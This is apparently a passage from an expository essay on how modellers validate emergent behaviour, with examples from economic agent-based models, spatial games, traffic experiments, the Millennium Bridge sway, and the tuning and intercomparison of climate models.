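The dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models that most central banks use lead to the opposite advice, because in them a weak response causes instability and a strong one prevents it. The difference comes from what people are assumed to know. In the equilibrium models, households and firms foresee that the bank will react strongly to inflation, and this expectation restrains inflation. In Mark-0 they look only at the past and present, so the bank's intention to react has no effect until it acts. Both groups of modellers know all of their own rules, but more simulation cannot settle which rules better describe real people. Gualdi and colleagues call this a matter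 for empirical investigation.

### Mapping the phases before calibrating

Bouchaud (2024), in *Navigating through Economic Complexity*, recommends that modellers find a model's phases and understand how each arises before calibrating it. A model usually has far fewer phases than parameters. A small error in a parameter has a small effect well inside a phase, but near a boundary it can change the outcome completely.

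Mark-0 illustrates the risk of calibrating first. Suppose the data come from ten calm years. A debt limit just above the crisis region and one far above it may both reproduce those years well. A slight tightening of credit would bring on recurring crises in the first case but do almost nothing in the second. Even if the fit can't distinguish these cases, a map would show the modeller that the difference matters.

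Bouchaud points out that the behavioural rules in Mark-0 are reasonable only while the economy works normally. They may describe how a normal economy becomes unstable, but people and central banks would stop following them once it collapsed. The boundary of a crisis region on such a map is therefore more trustworthy than the model's account of what happens inside it.

Drawing the map is also difficult because it can take so many runs. Testing ten values for each of two parameters takes 100 combinations. Doing the same for the version of Mark-0 with 14 parameters takes 100 trillion. Bouchaud notes that agent-based models often have hundreds of parameters. With 300, even two values each would give about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

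Usually only a few combinations of parameters, called stiff, have much effect on a model's output. *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models* (Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues, 2021) uses this to search for phases in Mark-0. Its program changes each parameter slightly, works out which combination affects unemployment most, takes a step in that direction and repeats. The stiffest direction generally pointed towards the nearest phase boundary.

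When they varied only the interest rate and Θ, the parameter paired with R, one walk through the map reached all four phases. A second reached three but not the crises, which occupy only small pockets of the map, and a third reached only two before it arrived at extreme interest rates. When they repeated the first walk with all 14 parameters free, it did not reach full employment. Bouchaud's later summary that the method recovered the four phases is therefore true only of the best walks. However, the search did identify the share of their money that households spend as a key parameter, which the original hand-drawn map had not.

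The number of runs needed at each step grows in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas the number needed for a full grid grows exponentially. Naumann-Woleske and colleagues ran the model 40 times per parameter at each step, so a model with 300 parameters would need 12,000 runs per step. That may be feasible for a model as simple as Mark-0, but detailed models take longer to run. With two parameters, the method needed at least as many runs as a standard way of spreading test points evenly, which found all four phases in about 580 runs. The researchers expect their method to do better as the number of parameters grows, but they did not test this.

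### Searching for patterns that nobody expected

The evolutionary search by Chérel and colleagues avoids part of this problem by keeping track of what a model does instead of trying to cover all its parameter values. The modeller first chooses two or three measurements that describe a run, and divides their possible values into small boxes. The search then works as follows:

1. The program runs the model with random parameter values and counts how many runs land in each box.
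2. It picks two of the parameter settings at random and keeps the one whose box has the lower count. It does this again to get a second "parent".
3. It mixes the parents' parameter values, changes them slightly at random and runs the model with the result.
4. It updates the counts. If several settings have landed in the same box, it keeps one of them at random and discards the rest.
5. It returns to step 2 until the modeller stops it.

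Settings that produce rare behaviour have more descendants, and those descendants are more likely to produce something new. Ordinary calibration would instead favour settings that bring the model closer to the data.

Chérel and colleagues first tried the search on a model of collective motion with 128 simulated birds. Each bird turns away from a neighbour that is too close, and otherwise steers towards its neighbours' average direction and position. The search tested 100,000 settings of five parameters, such as how far the birds see, and ran each setting 100 times. It measured the size of the largest group, how much neighbours moved relative to one another, and how fast the birds travelled. Physicists had already described five kinds of behaviour: birds that scatter like a gas, and flocks that are either solid or liquid and either moving or stationary. Besides these five, the search found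 flocks that were contracting.

They recorded only the median of each measurement over the 100 runs. This makes the results less noisy, but it would hide a crash that happened in ten of the runs. The search also cannot detect anything that the modeller has not chosen to measure. For example, it can find unexpected group sizes, but not that the birds always turn left.

The second model, a more realistic test, simulates the growth of 1,145 Soviet cities from 1959 to 1989 through trade between them. With calibrated parameters, it had reproduced the historical trends in total population and in the inequality between large and small cities. In about 36 million runs, the search found 4,555 distinct patterns. In some, the cities lost more than half of their combined population within 30 years, and most individual cities lost 90 per cent or more in the first 11 years. Chérel and colleagues count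 these patterns as evidence against the model's assumptions.

That verdict needs some care because they had deliberately allowed very wide ranges of parameter values, so an absurd result may show that a range was too wide rather than that a rule was wrong. They draw this conclusion themselves about a run in which the benefit of trade was more than twice its calibrated value. They thought another pattern, in which a couple of large cities keep growing while the rest shrink, was a plausible future for the region, but the model produced it only with implausible parameters. Somebody who knows about cities still has to judge the patterns the search finds.

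It also doesn't prove that the list is complete. New patterns stopped appearing after about 13.5 million runs. Chérel and colleagues explain that a search may stall because the model can't produce any other patterns, or because the remaining ones come from a tiny region of parameter values that the search is unlikely to reach. The crisis phase of Mark-0, for example, is important but occurs only in a very small region.

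### Everyone at once or one at a time

A model can also produce striking collective behaviour that is an artefact, meaning that it comes from how the model was programmed and not from the mechanism it should represent. The best-known dispute about this concerns cooperation. In *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos*, Nowak and May (1992) put players on a square grid. Each either always cooperates or always defects, and plays against its eight neighbours and itself. Two cooperators get 1 point each, a defector gets b points from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. Then every player copies the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours.

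Defectors would take over if everyone played against everyone else. On the grid, with b between 1.8 and 2, cooperators survived in constantly changing patterns and made up about 32 per cent of the players on average. Nowak and May suggested that living in a fixed place could be enough to sustain cooperation, even among players with no memory or foresight.

All the players in this model change at the same moment. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, Huberman and Glance (1993) argued that nothing in nature keeps individuals in step like this. When they let the players change one at a time, in random order, the defectors took over completely.

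A straight border between cooperators and defectors shows why timing matters. When b is 1.9, a defector on the border scores 5.7 from its three cooperating neighbours, while a cooperator on the border scores 6, counting the game against itself. Each defector on the border therefore has a cooperating neighbour with a higher score. If these defectors all switch at once, the cooperators gain a whole row and the border stays straight.

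If only one defector switches, the defectors on either side of it gain a fourth cooperating neighbour and score 7.6. No cooperator next to them scores more than 7, so they keep defecting, and the player that switched switches back at its next opportunity. Cooperators can no longer advance along the border. A defector at the corner of a block has five cooperating neighbours and scores 9.5, more than any cooperator can get, so defectors continue to spread from corners.

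By the same arithmetic, the result depends on b. When b is below 1.75, a defector with four cooperating neighbours scores less than 7, so it switches as well, and the cooperators can advance one player at a time. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994) made a similar argument in reply, in *Spatial Games and the Maintenance of Cooperation*, and found that cooperators and defectors could also coexist when players changed one at a time, for other values of b, and when players imitated their neighbours partly at random.

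The original patterns did depend on simultaneous updating, so Huberman and Glance had found a real artefact. The more general claim, that spatial structure can sustain cooperation, survived in a narrower form. One-at-a-time updating isn't always the correct choice, however. Insects that breed once a year come closer to changing in step than people who change their minds on different days. Chérel and colleagues updated all their birds simultaneously so that the order of calculation could not affect the result, but simultaneous updating is also an arbitrary choice. If the timing in the real system is unknown, a modeller can at least run both versions and see which results they share.

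The glider in the Game of Life is just as sensitive. If its top cell dies before the other cells update, the dead cell diagonally below it to the left has two live neighbours instead of three, so it stays dead and the glider does not form its next shape. Simultaneous updating is part of the game's definition, so this sensitivity is not an artefact. It would be one if somebody used the glider to explain how a real colony of bacteria moves.

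### Rounding errors that look like behaviour

Even when the modeller has chosen the right rules and timing, the computer may not follow them exactly. Most programs store numbers in binary with a limited number of digits, and even 0.1 has no exact binary form. In the usual format, adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999 instead of 1.

*The Ghost in the Model* (Polhill, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2005) examines rounding errors in two published agent-based models, one of land use and one of a stock market. These errors are most dangerous where a rule compares two numbers. Suppose that 1,000 simulated people each save 0.1 per month and buy a house as soon as they have at least 1. By the rules, they all buy in month 10. In the program, each person's savings that month are short of 1 by about one part in ten thousand trillion, so they all wait until month 11. The error would be too small to notice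 in an average, but here it delays every purchase by a month. A modeller who noticed the delay might look for its cause in how the people interact.

Exact ties like this are common in models with round numbers and identical agents, but randomness makes them rare. In this example, the modeller could remove the error by counting savings in whole tenths. More generally, a modeller can rerun a model with more digits, or write the same formula in a different but equivalent way, and check whether the behaviour changes. This is verification, and it needs no real-world data. It is harder than usual in a model with emergent behaviour because the modeller often has no independent idea of what the correct output looks like.

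The equations of the reduced model supply such an idea for the crises in Mark-0. They treat time as continuous, so the waves do not depend on all firms acting at the same instant. The waves also persist when the debt limit is blurred, so a tiny rounding error at the limit cannot be their cause. Few agent-based models have a simplified version that can be solved on paper, and without one, a surprising result may come from the rules or from a mistake in the program.

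## Experiments on traffic and crowds

In a few experiments, researchers have measured real people individually while collective behaviour emerged among them. No programming error can explain the results, and researchers can compare what each person did with what the group did. The most useful cases are drivers on a ring road, drivers in a long line, and crowds on a swaying footbridge in London.

### Jams on a ring road

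Traffic engineers and physicists long disagreed about whether a jam needs a bottleneck, such as an accident or a narrower stretch of road. Some engineers held that every jam starts at one, and that people who see no cause have not looked far enough. In the 1990s, physicists found that jams could form in their models without a bottleneck. A Japanese team that included the physicist Yuki Sugiyama tested this with real cars and published the result in 2008.

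The team put 22 cars on a flat circular track 230 metres round, with about 10.5 metres of road per car. The drivers were told to drive steadily at 30 km/h, according to an Institute of Physics release, *An accident?* (2008). The cars started evenly spaced and at the same speed. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) reports that a jam formed after about ten minutes. Cars in the jam stopped briefly and then left its front at up to 40 km/h, according to *Shockwave traffic jam recreated for first time* (2008).

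The jam on the track could form without any driver making a serious mistake. If one driver gets slightly too close and brakes, the next may react a little late and brake harder, and so on until a car further back has to stop. The jam then travels backwards, because cars leave it at the front and join it at the rear. For example, if stopped cars stand 8 metres apart from front bumper to front bumper, and one pulls away every 1.44 seconds, the front of the jam moves backwards at 20 km/h even though every car drives forwards.

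Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, measured about the same speed in a larger version of the experiment, and jams on real expressways also move at about that speed. They ran between 10 and 40 cars on a 314-metre circle inside a baseball stadium and used a laser scanner to locate each car to within 16 centimetres. Traffic flowed smoothly with 25 cars and jammed with 28 or more. But with 28 to 30 cars, smooth and jammed flow both occurred at the same density, so the number of cars alone did not determine whether traffic jammed.

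The critical density was therefore between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre, and the 2008 track, with 96, was just above it. On an expressway the critical density is about 25, but the cars there travel at 120 km/h instead of 40. Drivers who go three times as fast need about three times the gap, so 25 cars per kilometre on the expressway corresponds to about 75 on the track, which is reasonably close to the measured range. These results are encouraging for validation because models had predicted the jams beforehand, and two collective quantities, the speed of the jam and, after adjusting for car speed, the critical density, carried over from students circling in a stadium to ordinary traffic.

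However, the figures come almost entirely from the second day of the experiment. On the first day the drivers were very cautious, and their speeds did not fluctuate more as the track filled up, even with 35 or 40 cars. Tadaki and colleagues left those sessions out of most of their analysis because the drivers did not seem to be going at the speed they wanted. That is a fair reason, but the difference between the two days means that the critical density depends on how people drive. A modeller who had seen only the first day might have concluded that crowding slows traffic without making it unstable.

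### A line of 25 cars

A model can correctly predict that jams form but not how they grow. Jiang, Hu and colleagues measured the growth directly in *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following* (2014). They sent 25 cars along a 3.2-kilometre stretch of suburban road in Hefei, China. A satellite receiver in each car recorded its position and speed ten times a second. In each run the lead car held a constant speed, between about 7 and 50 km/h. The other drivers drove normally but could not overtake.

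Jiang and colleagues compared the results with four standard "car-following" models, in which each driver responds to the car in front. All four assume that in steady traffic there is exactly one spacing for each speed. In the simplest, the optimal velocity model, a car's speed v changes at the rate

dv/dt = k·[V(Δx) − v] + ξ

where Δx is the distance to the car in front, V(Δx) is the speed the driver wants at that distance, k is how strongly the driver corrects the difference, and ξ is a small random acceleration. With the values that Jiang and colleagues used, a car moving steadily at 25 km/h should stay about 21 metres behind the next one, and at 30 metres its driver should want to do 55 km/h. One of the real drivers, at around 25 km/h, stayed about 15 metres behind for a while and then let the distance grow to more than 30 metres, with hardly any change of speed.

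The models also failed to reproduce the behaviour of the line as a whole. Jiang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of each car's speed rose from the front of the line to the back. When the leader drove at about 15 km/h, some cars near the back occasionally stopped. At higher speeds, the standard deviation grew quickly over the first few cars and then more slowly, which gives a concave curve. All four models produced a convex curve, with growth that was slow at first and faster towards the back.

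Simple arithmetic suggests where the two shapes come from. If every driver enlarges the speed swings of the car in front by 10 per cent, a swing of 1 km/h grows to 2.6 km/h at the tenth follower and 9.8 km/h at the twenty-fourth, so the curve bends upwards. If every driver instead passes on the swings unchanged and adds an independent fluctuation of 1 km/h, the variances add up. The standard deviation is then 3.2 km/h at the tenth follower and 4.9 km/h at the twenty-fourth, and the curve bends downwards. The four models included some randomness, but evidently too little of the right kind.

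Jiang and colleagues then let the preferred spacing vary. In one of the revised models, the time gap that a driver wants to keep jumps to a new random value between 0.5 and 1.9 seconds, about every seven seconds on average. At 40 km/h, that is 6 to 21 metres. All four revised models gave concave curves, and the model with random time gaps also matched the size of the fluctuations. Jiang and colleagues reported only one set of parameter values for each standard model, so better calibration might have removed part of the original mismatch. But Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2015), in *On some experimental features of car-following behavior and how to model them*, found that two more standard models disagreed with their data, and *Experimental and Empirical Investigations of Traffic Flow Instability* (2018) confirmed the concave growth in a line of 51 cars. The revised model's predictions for a line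 of 600 cars were still untested when Jiang and colleagues published them.

A test of single drivers could easily miss such a mistake. Take one model in which drivers enlarge each swing by 5 per cent and another in which they enlarge it by 10 per cent. For a swing of 1 km/h, the models differ by 0.05 km/h at the first follower, whereas the receivers in Hefei could be wrong by 1 km/h in any one reading. At the twenty-fourth follower, the swing is 3.2 km/h in one model and 9.8 km/h in the other. A modeller could reasonably accept either as a description of one driver, and one of them would be badly wrong about the line. (Jiang and colleagues did not first fit their models to single drivers, so they did not demonstrate this directly.)

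The optimal velocity model was one of the models in which physicists first saw jams form without a bottleneck, so the ring road experiment supported it, but the experiment with a line of cars counted against it. The model may still be good enough for studying whether jams can arise spontaneously, but it would poorly predict how far back in a queue cars start to stop.

### The Millennium Bridge

The London Millennium Bridge, a shallow suspension footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. Whenever it was crowded, it swayed sideways so much that many people had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades. It closed two days later.

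The design calculations for the London Millennium Bridge correctly predicted its vertical movement. Two engineers from Arup, the firm that designed the bridge, explain in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* that no method existed for calculating its sideways movement. Engineers had paid little attention to it. A walker's sideways force is only about a tenth of the vertical force (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021, *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*), and engineers assumed that the sideways forces of people out of step would cancel. But people walk differently on a moving deck, so tests at the base of a validation hierarchy, such as shaking the empty bridge or watching people on a pavement, would have missed the problem.

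The designers did not know to consider this kind of swaying, although it had been recorded before. A German footbridge had swayed under 300 to 400 people in 1972, and somebody had filmed the Auckland Harbour Bridge doing the same under a crowd of demonstrators in 1975. Belykh and colleagues list about thirty such bridges, though some of those cases came later. The early reports had not reached most practising engineers, so a search of old records would have helped the designers more than a better simulation.

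Arup measured the missing interaction in laboratories and then with crowds on the bridge, starting with 100 people in July 2000. The average sideways force per walker was proportional to the sideways speed of the deck and acted in the direction the deck was moving. Damping, the resistance that brings a swaying structure to rest, acts against the movement. Each walker therefore cancels a little of the bridge's damping, and once enough people are walking, none is left and the swaying grows.

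Newland, an engineer who advised the trust that funded the bridge, describes the best-known test in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*. People joined in small groups on the north span, which can hold perhaps 700, and walked at the pace that matched its sideways vibration. The movement increased only slightly until 166 people were walking, then suddenly became so violent that the test had to stop.

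In Newland's formula, the remaining damping falls linearly to zero as the number of walkers rises to the critical number, so 83 walkers would have halved it. The north span needed more than four times its original damping to carry 700 people. Arup aimed higher because the centre span sways more slowly and needs more damping. It raised the damping from 1 per cent or less of critical damping, the level at which a displaced bridge returns to rest without swinging past, to between 15 and 20 per cent. To do this, it installed 37 viscous dampers, which work like the shock absorbers in a car, and more than 50 heavy masses on springs. The work cost about $8.9 million, according to *Explaining Why the Millennium Bridge Wobbled* (2005).

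On 30 January 2002, 2,000 people crossed the London Millennium Footbridge three times at different speeds. The accelerations were typically less than a sixth of the agreed limits. *Damper Retrofit of the London Millennium Footbridge*, by Taylor, the head of the company that made the viscous dampers, puts the peak acceleration at 0.6 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity, compared with 25 per cent on the opening day.

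### Falling into step

Arup's engineers believed that walkers caused the swaying by falling into step with the bridge. A chance coincidence of footsteps moves the deck slightly, people find it more comfortable to walk in time with it, and their pushes then add up. Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues (2005), in *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge*, turned this idea into a mathematical model with two equations:

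M·d²X/dt² + B·dX/dt + K·X = G·Σ sin Θᵢ

dΘᵢ/dt = Ωᵢ + C·A·sin(Ψ − Θᵢ + α)

In the first equation, X is the sideways displacement of the bridge, M, B and K are its mass, damping and stiffness, and each walker i pushes with a force of at most G. The angle Θᵢ is the walker's position in the cycle of left and right steps. In the second equation, Ωᵢ is the walker's natural pace, A and Ψ describe the size and timing of the bridge's swing, α is a fixed lag, and C is how readily walkers adjust to the bridge. If C is zero, all walkers keep their natural pace however the bridge moves.

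In this model, swaying and synchrony start together when the crowd reaches the size

N = 4ζK / (π·G·C·P)

where ζ is the damping as a fraction of the critical value, and P measures how many people naturally walk at the bridge's own frequency. The values that Strogatz and colleagues used (ζ = 0.0075, K = 4.73 million, G = 30, C = 16 and P = 0.63, in metric units) give about 149 people, not far from the 166 in the test.

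That agreement is weak evidence, because nobody had measured C independently. Strogatz and colleagues estimated it by comparing their simulations with the crowd tests. Doubling C would halve the critical crowd, so adjusting C could make the model match almost any threshold. The stronger evidence is that the model reproduced, without further adjustment, how fast the swaying built up, how large it became, and the proportionality between force and movement that Arup had measured. A different model based on synchronisation, in *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges*, also agreed closely with the tests.

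### Swaying without synchrony

Four days after the bridge opened, the physicist Brian Josephson wrote a letter that blamed its wobble on people's efforts to keep their balance rather than on walking in step. Belykh and colleagues developed this explanation in 2021. One of them, Allan McRobie, had also helped develop the 2005 model.

Two walkers who are completely out of step can still push a bridge further in the direction in which it is already moving. Suppose their steps are mirror images, so that one has just put a foot down 50 millimetres to the left of the body's centre and the other 50 millimetres to the right. Each leaning leg pushes the deck outwards with about 0.64 newtons per millimetre for a person of average size, so both push with 32 newtons and the forces cancel. If the deck then carries both feet 5 millimetres to the left before the bodies follow, the first foot is 55 millimetres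 from the body's centre and pushes left with about 35 newtons, while the second is 45 millimetres away and pushes right with about 29. Together, the walkers now push the bridge to the left with about 6 newtons.

Averaged over many steps and many people, this gives a total damping of

c = c₀ + N·σ

where c₀ is the bridge's own damping, N the number of walkers and σ the average contribution of each, which is usually negative. The swaying begins when N exceeds −c₀/σ. If the bridge had a damping of 100 units and each walker removed 0.6, the 167th walker would make the total negative.

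Belykh and colleagues checked this formula in three simulations, adding up to 275 walkers one at a time. In the first, the walkers' steps follow a fixed clock, so they cannot synchronise with the bridge. In the second they can adjust their timing a little, and in the third they synchronise readily. In all three, the bridge's large movements started at about the point where the total damping fell below zero. In the second and third, the swaying then brought the walkers more into step.

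An earlier study of the third model had predicted the critical crowd size and, with some caveats, supported synchronisation as the cause. It simulated a fixed number of people on the bridge for a long time, then repeated the run with a larger crowd. By the end of a long run, the bridge is swaying and the walkers are in step, so the result does not show which came first. The same equations led to the opposite conclusion about the cause when the crowd grew gradually, as it had in the real test.

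If Belykh and colleagues are right, the 2005 model reproduced the threshold and much of what followed with the wrong mechanism. Checking the model against the threshold could not have revealed the error, because in both theories the critical crowd is proportional to the bridge's damping. The threshold does not firmly support the newer theory either. Belykh and colleagues used a damping coefficient about 2.7 times as large as the one in the 2005 model, for a span of the same mass, so a close match to 166 would depend on that choice as much as on how they modelled walking.

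### Telling the mechanisms apart

The most direct test is to record many walkers' footfalls as a crowd grows. If synchronisation starts the swaying, the steps should become more regular before or as the bridge begins to move strongly, whereas if loss of damping starts it, the bridge should move first. Video from the opening day shows heads and shoulders rocking in time with the deck, but Belykh and colleagues point out that this would happen under either explanation, and they know of no footage that shows synchronised feet. The test with 166 people cannot distinguish between the explanations, because the organisers had told them to walk at the bridge's pace.

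Vibration frequencies can also be used to test whether people must walk in step to make a bridge sway. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, instruments recorded two sideways vibrations at once, at 0.53 and 0.77 cycles per second, as crowds returned from a balloon festival. Neither matched the average walking pace, and nobody can keep in step with both. Arup's own tests had already suggested that walking in step is unnecessary, since they found no lower limit to the frequencies at which crowds could excite a bridge. The centre span of the Millennium Bridge sways about once every two seconds, so people would have to walk at about half their usual pace to keep time with it.

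There is some evidence of synchronisation on other bridges. Researchers who filmed a crowd on the Toda Park Bridge in Japan estimated that up to a fifth of the people walked in time with the bridge, and sensors on walkers' waists at another Japanese bridge showed them drifting in and out of step with the deck. For most of the other bridges, Belykh and colleagues list "no evidence", which may only mean that nobody measured the walkers. *Lateral excitation of bridges by balancing pedestrians* is more useful because it reports that some measurements on site showed no sign of synchronisation at the onset of the vibrations.

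The newer explanation also depends on how individual walkers place their feet, which is still unsettled. In one simulated example, walkers who placed their feet according to their speed relative to the moving deck steadied the bridge, while those who used their speed relative to the fixed ground made it sway more. Treadmill experiments with virtual reality give some support to the fixed-ground rule, but nobody knows the mix of the two in a real crowd. The general formula for σ also fails when people walk exactly at the bridge's frequency, as the 166 people were trying to do. For that case Belykh and colleagues rely on simulation, in which the loss of damping still came first.

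The dampers work under both explanations, and Arup could choose them without knowing the mechanism because it had measured the force on the real bridge. The dispute matters more for a new bridge that sways only 0.4 times a second. A designer who believed in synchronisation might leave out the dampers, reasoning that nobody walks that slowly. Belykh and colleagues warn that this would be dangerous.

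### Systems that nobody can test whole

These experiments succeeded because researchers could keep adding cars or walkers until something changed, and in the stadium three more cars were enough. Arup's engineers warn that a bridge's good performance below the critical load "is not a guide to its future performance" above it. Nobody can run the same kind of test on the climate or an untested weapon by pushing it past a suspected threshold. The experiments also cannot show how common such thresholds are. Researchers studied the Millennium Bridge because it swayed, and they seldom run crowd tests on bridges that behave as predicted.

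An engineer might still have predicted the bridge's threshold from a smaller crowd. If 83 people halve the damping and it declines linearly, 166 people will reduce it to zero. But the engineer would first have to suspect that walkers affect the damping, and then assume that the decline stays linear. A larger crowd on the bridge could test that assumption. Where no such test is possible, confidence in the assumption has to come from theory or from similar systems that people have already pushed past the threshold.

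## Climate models: tracing errors and comparing models

Climate scientists have only one planet to study and no control to compare it with. Many important climate patterns, such as monsoons, jet streams and El Niño, arise from interactions among air, ocean, ice and land that no laboratory can reproduce at full scale.

*Futures of climate modeling* describes how climate models began with the physics of the atmosphere and ocean and expanded into "Earth system models", which also simulate ice, chemistry and living things. *Multi-model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020) reports that even a general circulation model, which simulates the movement of air and water around the globe, can have several million lines of code. A typical model divides the atmosphere into columns roughly 100 kilometres across. Most clouds are much smaller, so the model uses formulas to estimate their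 combined effect from average conditions in each column, such as temperature and humidity. Modellers call such formulas parameterisations and often know their constants only roughly.

### Modules that compensate for one another

Programmers divide a climate model into modules for clouds, sea ice, soil and so on. In 2010 the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that, despite this division, it is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible to trace a wrong result to the module responsible, because modellers adjust the modules to work with one another. Observations then test the model only as a whole, a situation that philosophers call confirmation holism. Lenhard and Winsberg also expected different models to keep giving different forecasts.

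Suppose a model's clouds reflect 3 watts per square metre too much sunlight and its sea ice reflects 3 watts too little, so the total is right. If a modeller now installs a perfect cloud module, the simulated planet absorbs 3 watts too much, and anyone who judges modules by their effect on the whole model will prefer the old one. The errors may also stop cancelling in a warmer climate. If half the ice melts, its error may shrink to 1.5 watts while the clouds still reflect 3 watts too much. Such errors are comparable to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which traps about 4 watts per square metre.

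Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, attributes the erosion of modularity to three techniques. Parameterisation gives a module constants that nobody can derive from theory. Tuning sets those constants so that the whole model behaves well, so they may compensate for faults elsewhere in the model. Kludging adds a patch that makes the program work although nobody can fully explain why. All three tie a module to the particular model around it, until modellers can hardly tell how the equations produce the model's behaviour. In the published version, Lenhard claims only that modularity "tends to" degenerate, so some models may have kept it.

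The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg has been unusually open about how it tunes its climate model. While developing a new version, its modellers corrected several fairly large coding errors in the treatment of clouds, convection and turbulence, which had partly cancelled one another out. At one stage, the new version had a climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) of about 7°C, twice that of its predecessor. The team deliberately lowered it to about 3°C, mainly by changing how the model represents clouds (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020, *Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*). The predecessor had warmed too much, and the team wanted the new version to better match the warming observed since the nineteenth century.

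That match now results from calibration, so it cannot also be an independent test. Mauritsen and Roeckner report a survey in which 35 per cent of modellers rated twentieth-century warming as very important or decisive in developing a model, while 30 per cent would not consider it at all. A good fit to that warming is therefore stronger evidence for some models than for others.

### Errors that modellers have traced

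O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies to Lenhard and Winsberg that climate scientists do succeed in diagnosing errors. O'Loughlin suggests that these scientists have a working knowledge of how their models behave, even if they can't fully put it into words. O'Loughlin recommends that they build on this knowledge by stating in advance which errors they expect and compiling an "error repertoire" for later reference.

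The latest completed round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), in which modelling groups around the world run the same experiments, provided a good test of the argument about holism. *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) revisits that argument because several CMIP6 models had climate sensitivities outside the consensus range. In *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, Zelinka and colleagues (2020) found values above 4.5°C in 10 of 27 models. They traced the general increase mainly to low clouds outside the tropics, which thinned or shrank more with warming than in the previous round's models.

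Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2022) traced an error in one American model, CESM2, in *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2*. The model's sensitivity was above 5°C, and it made the last ice age much colder than natural records such as sediments indicate. The researchers swapped different versions of the cloud modules into the model and found that the excess cooling came from the new treatment of cloud droplets and ice, which included an inappropriate cap on the number of ice particles. When they removed the cap and calculated the cloud processes in shorter time steps, most of the excess cooling disappeared. The sensitivity fell to about 4°C, and the model still simulated twentieth-century warming well.

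This case shows that researchers can sometimes trace such errors, but also why it is difficult. The twentieth-century climate had not exposed the fault, so the researchers needed evidence from a very different one. They also needed modules separate enough to swap. Even then, a swap shows only which change removes a symptom, and the new module might be compensating for some other fault. The cap also made no physical sense, which gave Zhu and colleagues a better reason to remove it.

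### Winds that change direction

High above the equator, between about 16 and 50 kilometres up, the wind blows eastwards for about a year, then westwards for about a year, and so on. A full cycle, called the quasi-biennial oscillation, takes 28 months on average. It is one of the most regular patterns in the atmosphere apart from the daily and yearly cycles, but nothing outside the atmosphere sets its period. James Holton and Richard Lindzen developed the standard explanation around 1970:

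1. Tropical storms send waves upwards. Some carry eastward momentum and others westward momentum.
2. Suppose that a layer of air is already moving eastwards. Eastward waves that travel at about the same speed cannot get through it. They give up their momentum on its lower side, so the eastward wind gradually moves down, by about a kilometre a month.
3. Westward waves pass through this layer and give up their momentum higher up, where they create a westward wind.
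4. The westward wind moves down in turn. The eastward layer beneath it becomes thinner and finally disappears, which lets eastward waves reach the upper levels again.

The individual waves last from less than an hour to a few weeks, so studying them one at a time would reveal no sign of a 28-month cycle. In 1978 Alan Plumb and Angus McEwan reproduced the effect in a ring-shaped tank of salt water that was denser towards the bottom. They moved a flexible membrane up and down in a pattern that favoured neither direction. The water still began to flow round the ring, and the flow periodically reversed.

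The oscillation is harder to reproduce in global models than in the tank, because the models' layers must be thin enough to show the descending winds and many of the waves are too small for the grid. Richter, Anstey and colleagues (2020), in *Progress in Simulating the Quasi-Biennial Oscillation in CMIP Models*, counted no models with the oscillation in CMIP's third round, five in the fifth and 15 in the sixth. This is progress, although the simulated winds are usually too weak in the lower stratosphere.

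Reproducing the oscillation's 28-month period is weak evidence for a model, since modellers can tune the strength of the small waves to get it. A change of climate is a better test of whether models simulate the same mechanism. In *Response of the Quasi-Biennial Oscillation to a warming climate in global climate models*, Richter, Butchart and colleagues compared simulations from 11 models with carbon dioxide at twice today's level. The period became eight months shorter in some models and up to 13 months longer in others. The winds weakened in all 11 models.

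In February 2016, the atmosphere's quasi-biennial oscillation broke its pattern. A westward wind appeared in the middle of an eastward layer a little over 20 kilometres up, which had not happened in the about 27 cycles since regular records began in 1953. Osprey, Butchart and colleagues (2016), in *An unexpected disruption of the atmospheric quasi-biennial oscillation*, found that the main cause was waves that carried momentum sideways from the northern hemisphere. The standard explanation of the oscillation includes only waves that travel upwards. Seasonal forecasts had not predicted the disruption.

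Osprey and colleagues did, however, find similar events, very occasionally, in some climate simulations. A deliberate search of the simulations might therefore have revealed before 2016 that such a disruption was possible, though not when it would happen. A second disruption followed in the winter of 2019–20, this time mainly because of waves from the southern hemisphere. Anstey, Banyard and colleagues (2021), in *Prospect of Increased Disruption to the QBO in a Changing Climate*, infer that such events will probably become more common, because in models more wave momentum travels towards the equator as the climate warms. Since those models disagree even about the oscillation's future period, that forecast deserves less confidence than the explanation of the events already observed.

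### When models agree

Jebeile and Crucifix report that researchers generally agree projections should not rely on a single model. Averaging several models helps if their errors are independent. If ten models each have a typical error of 1°C, independent errors would partly cancel, leaving the average with an error of about 0.3°C. But if any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average would still have a typical error of about 0.7°C, and adding a thousand more models would hardly reduce it.

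Climate models share a great deal because their makers learn the same theories, compare their results with the same observations, and often reuse modules or whole sections of code from other groups. Jebeile and Barberousse (2021), in *Model spread and progress in climate modelling*, therefore argue that making models more independent does more to improve an average of their results than making those results more similar. This is sensible, because a narrower spread may only mean that groups have copied one another.

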